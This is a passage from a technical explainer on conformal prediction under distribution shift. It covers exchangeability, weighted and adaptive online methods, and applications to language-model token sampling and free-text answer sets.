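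The experiments with people described earlier support Hullman's view that the value of prediction sets depends on the task and the alternative, but they do not show that readers understand the guarantee. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), Hullman lists misconceptions she found in papers on medical uses of the method, beginning with the claim that it provides individualised uncertainty. A reader of her earlier post warned against treating a set with a single answer as at least 90% certain, which is the mistake in the coin-toss example.

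## The exchangeability assumption and what happens when it fails

Every coverage guarantee so far, whether for all inputs together or for chosen groups, has assumed that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable. Formally, the random quantities Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) have the same joint distribution

for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n. In conformal prediction, each Z is an input together with its correct answer.

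Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. If an examiner draws questions without replacement from a pool of ten that contains three hard ones, the first question is hard with probability 3/10. If it is hard, the second is hard with probability only 2/9. The draws are dependent, yet every order of the same questions is equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that mixtures of exchangeable distributions are exchangeable too. For example, an examiner could toss a coin to choose between an easy pool and a hard pool, then take all the questions from that pool. An easy first question would make an easy second one more likely, but every order of the same questions would still be equally likely.

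*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* gives an example of independent coin tosses that aren't exchangeable. The chance of heads is slightly below one half on odd tosses and slightly above it on even ones, so swapping the first two tosses changes the joint distribution. Outcomes that all have the same distribution can also fail to be exchangeable. If each day's temperature resembles the previous day's, neighbouring days are more alike than distant ones, so reordering the days changes the joint distribution.

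### How a deployed system violates the assumption

Consider again the method whose prediction sets contain the correct answer for 97.5% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. With 80% easy questions, its coverage is 90%. If new users join and half the questions are now hard, coverage becomes

0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 60% = 78.75%.

The miss rate has more than doubled, although the model, the threshold and the coverage for each kind of question have not changed. A change in the mix can also raise coverage. If only 5% of the questions were hard, coverage would be 95.6%. Separate thresholds for easy and hard questions, each with 90% coverage, would have kept overall coverage at 90% for any mix.

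The calibration set can have the wrong mix of cases from the start if some answers are easier to obtain than others. On US election night, a forecaster can calibrate only on counties that have already reported, and when a county reports depends on its size and time zone. A company that calibrates on the questions its staff can check quickly has the same problem.

Drift is gradual change, and it can affect the answers as well as the questions. Users may ask who leads a country in the same words every year, but once the leader changes, the answer in an old calibration example is out of date.

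Follow-up questions depend on what the system said earlier. If a wrong answer leads a user to ask three more questions based on the same mistake, the four cases are related, and their order matters. *Split conformal prediction and nonexchangeable data* makes a similar point about time series, where the input for each prediction is usually the preceding values.

Users may also deliberately choose inputs for which the prediction set leaves out the correct answer. In the example with 19 calibration questions, the set contained every option to which the model assigned a probability of at least 23%. If someone searched for questions where the model assigned the correct option less than 23% and submitted only those, none of the sets would contain the correct option.

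The last violation is already present at calibration. Language models train on large collections of public text, which may include the test questions that a user later picks for calibration. Suppose the model has memorised 30% of these questions, and their scores are close to 0. About 10% of all calibration scores still lie above the threshold, but they all come from the other 70% of questions. About 14% of new questions therefore have scores above the threshold, and coverage is about 86% instead of 90%.

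### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends conformal prediction to *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the answer given the input stays the same. The method uses the *likelihood ratio* w(x), the probability (or density) of the input x under the new distribution divided by that under the old one.

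The proof changes the rank argument in one place. Imagine seeing the n calibration examples and the new case together, without knowing which is the new one. Under exchangeability, each of them is the new case with probability 1/(n + 1). Under covariate shift, the probability for case i is

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)),

because an input that is more common in the new distribution is more likely to have come from it. The method gives each calibration score this probability as its weight. It then goes up the sorted scores until the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α and takes that score as the threshold. The new case's own weight goes to an infinite score, which plays the part of the "+1" in the ordinary formula. With these weights, coverage is again at least 1 − α.

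In the example, easy questions fell from 80% to 50% of the total, so each has a ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Hard questions have a ratio of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Of 1,000 calibration questions, 20 easy and 80 hard ones had scores above the old threshold. Their combined weight is 20 × 0.625 + 80 × 2.5 = 212.5 out of 1,000, which matches the new miss rate of 21.25%. The method raises the threshold until no more than 10% of the weight lies above it. This restores average coverage, though hard questions may still have lower coverage than easy ones.

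Weighting makes the threshold less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples now determine much of it. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which is 640 for the 1,000 questions here. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression, calibrated it, and then drew a shifted test set that favoured certain values of two of the five inputs. The target was 90%.

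| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary split conformal | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary split conformal | 82.2% |
| Shift, weighted by the true ratio | 90.8% |
| Shift, weighted by an estimated ratio | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from split to split for the weighted method under shift than for the ordinary method on unshifted data. The ordinary method's coverage varied just as much when it used only the effective number of calibration examples, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

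Users rarely know the true ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabelled new inputs by training a classifier to tell these from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). The two collections can differ in size because any constant factor in the ratio cancels out. Tibshirani and colleagues tried logistic regression, which had the right mathematical form for this shift, and random forests, which are more flexible. The random forest sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which made the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Its intervals were also more variable, and some were much longer.

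The guarantee applies to the true ratio, which is much harder to estimate for text or other inputs with many dimensions than for five numerical inputs. A classifier that separates old questions from new ones perfectly would give the calibration questions no weight. The task is easier if the shift has a known, simple cause. If only the proportions of customer types have changed, and each type still asks the same kinds of questions, the ratio depends only on those proportions. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that reports only the share of its patients with a sensitive characteristic, which can be enough to compute the weights for another hospital's data.

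Weighting can't help with questions that could never have appeared in the calibration set, and weighting by inputs doesn't correct for outdated answers. The standard method also doesn't cover follow-up questions, because it assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes an extension to *feedback covariate shift*, where the distribution of the new input depends on earlier data. Computing the weights requires knowing how it depends on that data. An engineer whose algorithm selects the next experiment may know this, but nobody has an exact formula for what a person will ask next.

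### Fixed weights and the total variation bound

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* addresses changes that the user can't describe exactly. The user gives each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1 in advance, with higher weights for examples that probably resemble the new case. When conditions drift, these are usually the recent ones. The new case gets a weight of 1. As before, that weight is attached to an infinite score, and the threshold is the weighted quantile.

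The possible loss of coverage depends on the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. In the running example, the probability that a question is hard is 20% under the old mix and 50% under the new one. No other event's probability differs by more, so the distance is 0.3.

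Let dᵢ be the distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of cases and its distribution after example i and the new case trade places. Barber and colleagues prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0, so fixed weights do not weaken the guarantee. If the cases are independent and tᵢ is the distance between the distributions of example i and the new case, then dᵢ is at most 2tᵢ − tᵢ².

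For the change from 80/20 to 50/50, tᵢ is 0.3 for every calibration question, so dᵢ is at most 0.51. With a 90% target, the bound guarantees coverage of only about 39%, far below the actual 78.75%. The guarantee is this low because it must hold for any score and any two distributions this far apart. Fixed weights cannot improve it here, since all the calibration questions are equally far from the new one.

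The bound is more useful for slow drift. Suppose the distance between an example and the new case grows by at most 0.0001 for each step back in time, and the user has 1,000 examples. A natural choice of weights is ρ for the latest example, ρ² for the one before it, and so on, with ρ below 1. The loss of coverage is then at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − ρ). The table shows how ρ affects the bound and the effective number of examples.

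| Value of ρ | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 10 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 2 points | 199 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 points | 39 |

With a 90% target, ρ must be above 0.9. Otherwise, the infinite score has at least 10% of the total weight, and the method returns every possible answer.

After a sudden change k steps ago, the bound on the loss of coverage is ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.99, the bound is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300, so the guarantee is weak soon after the change, when the user needs it most.

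Conformal prediction can lose little coverage even when a sequence is far from exchangeable. Suppose the chance of heads in the coin example alternates between 49% and 51%. Over a long enough sequence, someone could detect the pattern with near certainty by comparing neighbouring tosses. But swapping one past toss with the new one barely changes the distribution of the sequence, so ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target still has coverage of at least 86%. Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper version of the bound that depends only on the nonconformity scores. Under this version, a change in the wording of questions doesn't lower the guaranteed coverage if the distribution of the scores stays the same.

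They tested fixed weights on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, predicting how much electricity was transferred between two states at 3,444 times. All three methods used full conformal prediction with linear regression and a 90% target, and ρ was 0.99. As a check, they repeated the test with the records in random order, which makes them exchangeable.

| Method | Coverage, original order | Average width, original order | Coverage, random order |
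|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| Fixed weights for the scores | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| Fixed weights for the scores and the regression | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

The ordinary method lost coverage mainly in the middle of the period, when the transfers were harder to predict. When the regression also gave recent records more weight, the model improved, so its intervals were narrower than the ordinary method's despite their higher coverage.

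The likelihood-ratio method can correct for a large shift if the user knows the form of the shift. Fixed weights can be used without that knowledge, but they protect coverage only if some calibration examples are close to the new case. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a user could tell from the data alone that the loss of coverage is likely to be large.

### Why the words of a text are not exchangeable

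A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This task resembles the classification problems above, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the answer, but the words of a text depend on one another, and rearranging them usually destroys the meaning. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

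*Nucleus sampling*, a common way of generating text, starts with the most probable token, adds others until their total probability exceeds a number p, such as 0.9, and then picks one of these tokens at random. This is the APS procedure with the stopping point fixed in advance. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) asked whether these sets of tokens contain the correct next token 90% of the time, and used conformal prediction to find the stopping point that would achieve this.

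They ran OPT models, a family of language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, which gave about 246,000 predictions. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by *entropy*, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, and computed a threshold for each group. The models were overconfident in every group, so each threshold had to be above 0.9 to reach 90% coverage. The overconfidence was greatest when entropy was low and slightly worse in larger models.

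Ravfogel and colleagues justify using the method on dependent words with a theorem by Oliveira and colleagues. The theorem applies to *mixing* sequences, in which distant items are nearly independent, and guarantees coverage of 1 − α minus a penalty. The penalty depends on how quickly the dependence fades, which is hard to know for language. They cite evidence that an older kind of language model used only about the last 200 words, and consider it reasonable to assume that newer models also fit the theorem. More directly, they obtained similar thresholds using one token per sentence, which removes most of the dependence.

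The corrected stopping points made little difference to the generated text. On 1,000 prompts, the 350-million-parameter model scored 0.933 with them and 0.920 with ordinary nucleus sampling on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing. On BERTScore, another similarity measure, the scores were 0.840 and 0.843, respectively.

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, select calibration examples separately for each token. They store the model's internal state and the nonconformity score for every token in a collection of calibration texts. At each generation step, they retrieve the 100 stored states closest to the current one and give closer states more weight. They use the weighted quantile of the retrieved states' scores as the threshold.

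The table compares the three methods at a 90% coverage target. Set size is the average share of the vocabulary included in the prediction set, and the nearest-neighbour results are for one of the three distance measures tested. M2M100 is a translation model.

| Task and model | Nucleus sampling: coverage, set size | Conformal nucleus sampling: coverage, set size | Nearest neighbours: coverage, set size |
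|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, M2M100 (400 million parameters) | 92.1%, 48% | 99.5%, 94% | 83.3%, 17% |
| German to English, M2M100 (1.2 billion) | 83.4%, 38% | 99.9%, 99% | 88.7%, 25% |
| Open text, OPT (350 million) | 89.1%, 5% | 99.1%, 90% | 94.3%, 17% |
| Open text, OPT (1.3 billion) | 89.5%, 5% | 99.1%, 88% | 95.4%, 20% |

Across all models, languages and distance measures, the nearest-neighbour method had coverage of 82.5–91.3% in translation and 93.5–96.9% on open text. Its sets were much smaller than those of conformal nucleus sampling but still large, since 17% of OPT's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is roughly 8,500 possible next tokens. On open text, ordinary nucleus sampling had coverage within about one percentage point of the target with far smaller sets.

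When Ulmer and colleagues added random noise to the models' internal states, the nearest-neighbour sets grew and coverage stayed close to the target. Conformal nucleus sampling returned almost the whole vocabulary. The quality of the generated text was again about the same for all sampling methods.

Neither method has a known guarantee for these results. The fixed-weight theorem requires weights chosen in advance, but the nearest-neighbour weights depend on the data, as Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge. They also could not estimate the total variation distances in the bound. All the coverage figures come from feeding the model a human-written text and checking its prediction at each step. When the model writes freely, it has generated the preceding words itself, and there is no correct next token to check its prediction against.

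Even exact coverage for each token would guarantee little about a whole answer. If each of 100 tokens independently had a 90% chance of being in its set, all 100 would be in their sets only about 0.003% of the time. Treating a whole question and its answer as a single example avoids both problems, because coverage then applies to the whole answer, and separate questions can be exchangeable even though the words within them are not.

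### Testing for a violation

The user can also use conformal p-values to detect that the data are no longer exchangeable. Each time the user learns the correct answer to a new question, they compute a p-value by comparing its score with all the earlier scores. Under exchangeability, and with ties broken at random, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. A run of small p-values means that recent answers fit the model worse than earlier ones did.

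The user can measure the evidence by betting against exchangeability. Starting with an imaginary capital of 1, they double it whenever the p-value is 0.1 or less and multiply it by 8/9 otherwise. Under exchangeability, the average factor is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the capital has no tendency to grow or shrink on average. Such a process is called a *martingale*. A result known as Ville's inequality shows that the chance of its ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the user continues. A capital of 100 is therefore strong evidence of a violation, and the user can check it after every question without raising the rate of false alarms. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* traces tests of this kind to Vovk, and notes that he and his colleagues had already used the electricity records to show that they were not exchangeable.

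Detection takes time, though. After the change from 80/20 to 50/50, about 21% of p-values are initially 0.1 or less, and the capital typically takes roughly 90 labelled questions to reach 100. In that time, the prediction sets miss about 19 correct answers, compared with 9 at the intended rate. If the share of hard questions rises only to 30%, coverage falls to 86.25%, and this bet typically loses capital over time, because the doublings are too rare to offset the losses between them. Even with the best pair of factors for that shift, reaching 100 would take about 650 labelled questions or more.

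The test also needs correct answers, so if experts check answers a month later, the alarm comes at least a month late. A user without labels can still test whether the questions have changed, with a score that depends only on the input, but this test cannot detect a change in the correct answers. A single adversarial question can cause a miss long before any test has enough evidence, and the user still needs a new threshold after an alarm. If correct answers arrive soon after each prediction, the user can instead use them to adjust the error level continuously.

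## Adjusting the error level online as data change

*Adaptive conformal inference* changes the error level after every case, so that sets grow after misses and shrink when there are none. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for data that change in unknown ways. The user still wants a miss rate of α, but the method computes each threshold from a separate *working level* αₜ, which usually starts at α. Once the user learns the correct answer to case t, the update is

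αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the answer and 0 if it contained it. The user chooses the *step size* γ, a positive number.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a covered case raises it by 0.005, so nine covered cases make up for one miss. The table shows five successive cases with 1,000 calibration scores.

| Case | Working level | Threshold | Result |
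|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 901st lowest score | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 946th | covered |
| 3 | 0.060 | 941st | miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 986th | covered |
| 5 | 0.020 | 981st | covered |

Adjusting the error level online requires no knowledge of how the data have changed, unlike weighting by a likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, the miss rate rose to 21.25% when the share of hard questions rose from 20% to 50%. The working level would at first fall by an average of 0.05 × (0.2125 − 0.1), or about 0.0056, per question, and the sets would grow until the miss rate was back near 10%. The user can also retrain the model or replace the calibration set while the adjustment is running.

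### Why the long-run miss rate is close to the target

Adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses),

and rearranging this gives

miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The miss rate can therefore be far from α only if the working level has moved a long way, and the method keeps it within limits. If the level falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible answer. A miss is then impossible, so the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the set is empty, which guarantees a miss, so the level falls. No single update is as large as γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. It follows that

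|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

For α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.95/50, or 0.019, so the miss rate is between 8.1% and 11.9%. The limit on excess misses is tighter because the level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.05, so there can be at most three more misses than the intended 100.

This argument does not use probability, so the bound holds for every sequence of cases, even if an adversary sees the threshold before choosing each question. Three misses in a row would lower the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and at least the next seven sets would then contain every possible answer. An adversary can make the sets useless in this way but cannot make them miss much more often than intended.

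*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to average coverage over the data stream. The useless method described earlier, which returns every possible answer 90% of the time, would achieve the same average. The bound is also loose over short periods. With γ = 0.005, the level could fall from near 1 to near 0 over 300 cases, which would allow a miss rate up to 67 percentage points above the target over those cases.

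### Tests on stock prices and election results

Gibbs and Candès therefore measured coverage over shorter periods in two experiments, both with a 90% target and γ = 0.005. In the first, they predicted the volatility of stocks, defined as the square of the daily return. Each day they refitted a standard financial model to the previous 1,250 trading days, or about five years, and compared its prediction with the errors from the same period. They then computed coverage over moving windows of 500 days.

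They examined 12 stocks and indices and chose four for the main comparison because a fixed error level had clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the fixed level failed to maintain coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage on all four stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Over 500 such days, the standard deviation of coverage is about 1.3 percentage points. The method also did well on the other eight.

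These results depended on the score, which was the prediction error divided by the predicted volatility. When Gibbs and Candès used the error alone, coverage swung much further from 90%, because errors are larger in turbulent markets. Dividing by the predicted volatility removes much of that change, so the adaptive method has less to correct. A larger γ partly made up for the worse score.

The second experiment imitated election night in 2020, when *The Washington Post* used conformalized quantile regression to predict county vote totals. Gibbs and Candès had data for 3,111 counties and began predicting after the first 500 had reported. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and at random within each zone, which simplified the real reporting order. With a fixed level, coverage over 300 counties dropped sharply when the time zone changed. The adaptive method kept it at about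 90% throughout, with only the fluctuations expected by chance.

### Choosing the step size

A small γ makes the method slow to respond to a change, while a large one makes the level jump about even when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès analyse the choice by comparing the working level with an ideal level, the one that would give a miss rate of exactly α at that moment. If the ideal level moves by an average of d from one case to the next, their bound on the squared gap between the actual miss rate and α is, in the simplest case,

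(1 + γ)d/γ + γ/2.

The first term reflects slow adaptation and the second unnecessary movement. The bound is lowest at γ = √(2d), which is about 0.014 for d = 0.0001. Even there, it allows a typical gap of 12 percentage points, so it is more useful as a guide for choosing γ than as a guarantee. It also assumes a fixed score and a particular model of how conditions change, and users rarely know d.

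In a later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) avoid choosing a single γ. They run eight copies of the adaptive method, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128, and use a weighted average of their working levels. After each case, they reduce each copy's weight according to its pinball loss. Suppose the correct answer would have been in the set at any level up to 0.04. A copy with a level of 0.02 has a loss of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, because its set was larger than necessary. A copy with a level of 0.10 has a loss of 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054, because its set missed the answer. The method also redistributes a small part of the total weight equally among the copies after each case, so a copy that did badly in the past can regain weight quickly when conditions change.

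The guarantee for this method applies to every stretch of a chosen length, which was 500 cases in the experiments. Over each stretch, the average loss exceeds that of the ideal levels by no more than a bound, which grows the more the ideal level moves. Drawing a conclusion about coverage from this requires further assumptions about how smoothly the scores vary. Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate is exactly α if the rate at which weights respond to losses and the share of weight redistributed both shrink to zero. But that would make the method give more weight to old cases and adapt more slowly, so they recommend keeping both constant or nearly so. With constant values, the long-run miss rate in their experiments could differ from α, but by too little to matter in practice.

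They compared it with a method from Zaffran and colleagues that also combines several step sizes but gives old and recent performance similar importance. In simulated data with small shifts, then large ones, then small ones again, the older method was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it. The older method did slightly better when the data did not change.

The 2022 paper also addresses a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that adaptive methods might reach the right average only by correcting earlier mistakes. The working level could swing from far too low to far too high, so that periods with too few misses cancelled out periods with too many. Coverage would then be too high when the level was low and too low when it was high. When Gibbs and Candès grouped the stock predictions by working level, coverage was close to 90% in most groups. This is good evidence for their combined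 method on those stocks, but not for adaptive methods in general.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) is about responding faster when the data change. It also describes a method by Bhatnagar and colleagues that combines several online learners.

### Adjusting the threshold directly

With a large γ, the adaptive method can often return sets that contain every possible answer. If γ = 0.1, two misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.08, and eight covered cases are needed to raise it back to zero. For stock prices, those eight intervals would be infinitely wide.

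Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, change the threshold qₜ itself instead of the level:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

Here η is the step size, and a miss raises the threshold by a finite amount. This method is called *quantile tracking*. If the scores lie between −b and b, the miss rate after T cases is within (b + η)/(ηT) of α, and the user does not need to know b. In a test on Amazon's daily share price from 2006 to 2014, a large step size gave both methods coverage very close to 90%. The adaptive method did so by often returning infinite intervals, while quantile tracking made much milder corrections.

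Its weakness is that a suitable η depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the margin on a house price is 5,000 dollars and η is 1,000. If the market changes and the margin should now be 23,000 dollars, each miss raises it by only 900 dollars, so it could take 20 misses in a row to catch up. In practice, Angelopoulos and colleagues set η to a tenth of the largest recent score. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) bases η on the difference between the highest and lowest recent scores.

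Quantile tracking is one part of *conformal PID control*, named after the proportional–integral–derivative controllers that engineers use to keep a quantity such as temperature near a target. The integral part adds a correction based on the total number of excess misses so far. This correction becomes infinite if the total gets too high, which guarantees long-run coverage even if the scores have no upper limit. But convergence can be slow. With the correction that Angelopoulos and colleagues use in their experiments, the guaranteed margin after T cases shrinks roughly as 1/log T, so halving the margin achieved after 1,000 cases takes a million cases.

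The third part, a *scorecaster*, is a second model that predicts how large the next errors will be. It can widen the intervals before a miss occurs, for example at times of day when electricity demand is hard to predict. The long-run guarantee holds no matter how poor its predictions are, but a bad scorecaster adds noise and can make the sets larger.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the full method on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, with 80% target coverage. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official combined forecast missed the actual number eight times. Conformal PID control missed it three times, raising coverage from 20% to 70%. Its scorecaster was trained on errors in other states, where deaths were rising at about the same time. Ten weeks is too short to estimate coverage precisely, but the example shows that data from elsewhere can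 help when a forecaster has to wait weeks for the correct answer.

*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines this approach with the idea of running several versions at once, by aggregating PID-based predictors online.

### Steps that become smaller

A constant step size can make coverage unstable even when the data distribution never changes. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that for independent draws from one source, quantile tracking with a fixed step and a fixed model will return both sets with 0% coverage and sets with 100% coverage infinitely often. Long runs of misses or of covered cases eventually occur by chance and push the threshold to these extremes. In the multiple-choice example, with a threshold of 0.77 and a step size of 0.05, six misses in a row would raise the threshold to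 1.04. No score can be that high, so the next set would contain every option.

Their remedy is to shrink the steps over time, for example by using t^(−0.6) as the step size for case t. If the data come from one source and the model stabilizes, the threshold converges to the correct value, and the coverage of each new set approaches 1 − α, provided the scores vary continuously. For arbitrary data, the long-run miss rate still converges to α, but more slowly. For scores between 0 and 1, the worst-case margins are as follows.

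| Step size | After 1,000 cases | After 45,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.05 | 2.1 percentage points | 0.05 points |
| t^(−0.6) | 12.6 points | 2.8 points |

In tests on Australian electricity demand and ImageNet photographs, the constant-step and shrinking-step versions both had long-run coverage near 90%. The coverage of individual sets, which Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated from separate data, was much steadier with shrinking steps. But average coverage over 1,000 cases was closer to 90% with the constant step. They attribute this to the constant-step method overcorrecting after a chance run of misses, by producing a very large set that is certain to contain the next answer. Comparing the two methods only by average coverage would therefore favour the less stable one.

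Small steps make the threshold slow to adapt if the data change late in the sequence. After 45,000 cases, a miss raises the threshold by only about 0.0015. The user can increase the step size again after detecting a change, and the long-run guarantee still holds if such increases are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too fast.

### The need for correct answers soon after each prediction

All of these methods adjust based on whether the last set contained the correct answer. A stock's volatility is known a day later, but many answers take longer to check, and Gibbs and Candès left delayed answers and answers that arrive in large batches as an open problem for their method. With a fixed delay, adding up the updates still shows that the long-run miss rate is correct, but the rate can be further from its target over a finite number of questions. If each answer arrives 200 questions late,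 the method could make almost 200 further misses before it responds to the first one. Over 1,000 questions, this can raise the miss rate by up to 18 percentage points.

Feedback is harder to obtain for open-ended questions, because an expert may have to read the whole answer to a legal or medical question, and many answers will never be checked. If experts check only 50 of 1,000 answers, the guarantee applies to the error rate on those 50, which is evidence about the rest only if the experts chose the 50 at random. Relying on user complaints is worse, because the system may count unreported misses as covered. If users report only half of the misses, a system with a 10% target will bring the reported rate to 10% while the true rate is 20%.

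Work on language models also uses the name "adaptive conformal inference" for a different procedure. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, combine scores from several language models to decide which claims in an answer to keep. Their guarantee comes from calibration within groups, as in the group-coverage methods described earlier, not from feedback after each answer.

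With free text, the method also loses the safeguard that limits the number of misses. When the working level falls below zero, the method must return a set that is certain to contain the correct answer. It can do this for a multiple-choice question by listing every option, but an open-ended question has too many possible answers to list. A language model could decline to answer instead, but the bound on misses would then hold only if the user counted each refusal as covered.

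## Returning a set of sampled answers, or none

Split conformal prediction works for a language model without any changes if each question lists its possible answers. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested this with LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each. For each question, they applied the softmax function to the model's raw outputs for the letters A to D to get four probabilities. They averaged these probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different example question, because the model's answers depend on the wording of the prompt. The nonconformity score was one minus an option's probability.

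They split each subject's questions randomly in half, 100 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. Average coverage met the 90% target in all 16 subjects. The table shows the average number of options per set for five of the subjects.

| Subject | 90% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
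| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Random scores would give sets of 3.6 options at 90% coverage and 3.2 at 80%, so this model's probabilities were almost no help in formal logic. The coverage guarantee held there too, but only because the sets contained nearly all the options. Some subjects had only about 50 calibration questions, and with that few, coverage for a single split has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

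Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another, which violates exchangeability. Calibrating on high school computer science gave coverage of only about 83% on business ethics. Coverage dropped less between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

The model's top answer was right much more often when the set contained only one option, so Kumar and colleagues suggest sending questions with large sets to a person. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) instead asks the model the question again with only the options in the set. The model then has fewer wrong answers to choose from, but it can't recover the correct answer if the set left it out. Sets with 90% coverage therefore limit the final accuracy to about 90%.

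### Why free text needs a different method

The ordinary procedure computes a score for every possible answer, which is impossible for free text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A program can sample answers from the model, but the samples may not include a correct one.

Free-text questions also tend to have many acceptable answers. A calibration example may record one correct program for sorting a list, while the model writes a different one that works equally well. A procedure that checks only for the recorded program would count the model's program as a miss.

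*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) deals with both problems by requiring only that the set contain at least one acceptable answer. The method builds the set by sampling from the model until the set probably contains one. An *admission function* gives an answer a value of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. For a program, the function could check whether the program passes a series of tests. For a trivia question, it could compare the answer with a reference.

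### When to stop sampling

Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that k samples are all unacceptable is 0.7ᵏ, which is 11.8% for six samples and 8.2% for seven. Seven samples are therefore enough to bring the miss rate below 10%.

Real questions differ in difficulty, so a fixed number of samples works less well. Suppose half the questions have a 55% chance of success per sample and the other half have 5%. The average is still 30%, but seven samples now miss 35% of the time, almost always on the hard questions. Bringing the overall miss rate below 10% takes 32 samples, far more than the easy questions need. A better rule would stop sooner on easy questions than on hard ones.

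Quach and colleagues look at the samples themselves to decide when to stop. Their procedure has three thresholds:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below λ₂, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above λ₁.
3. Otherwise, add it to the set, and stop if the confidence in the whole set is at least λ₃.
4. Return to step 1 unless the number of samples has reached a fixed limit.

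In their experiments, an answer's quality was the probability that the model gave it, adjusted for length. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They compared three measures of confidence in the set: the number of samples so far, the highest quality in the set, and the sum of the qualities.

For one news article, about boat wreckage off Oregon from the 2011 Japanese tsunami, the procedure drew 19 summaries and kept eight. Only the last of the eight met the admission function's requirement, a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 against a human summary. But the first had nearly the same content in slightly different words. The guarantee applies to whatever the admission function measures, which here was closeness to the wording of the human summary.

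### Choosing the thresholds with Learn then Test

Ordinary split conformal prediction sorts one list of scores to find one threshold. Here the three thresholds interact, so no single list gives the right combination. Quach and colleagues instead use *Learn then Test*, a framework that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021. For each combination of thresholds, it tests the hypothesis that the miss rate is above the tolerance ε. The user accepts the combination only if the calibration data give strong evidence against that hypothesis.

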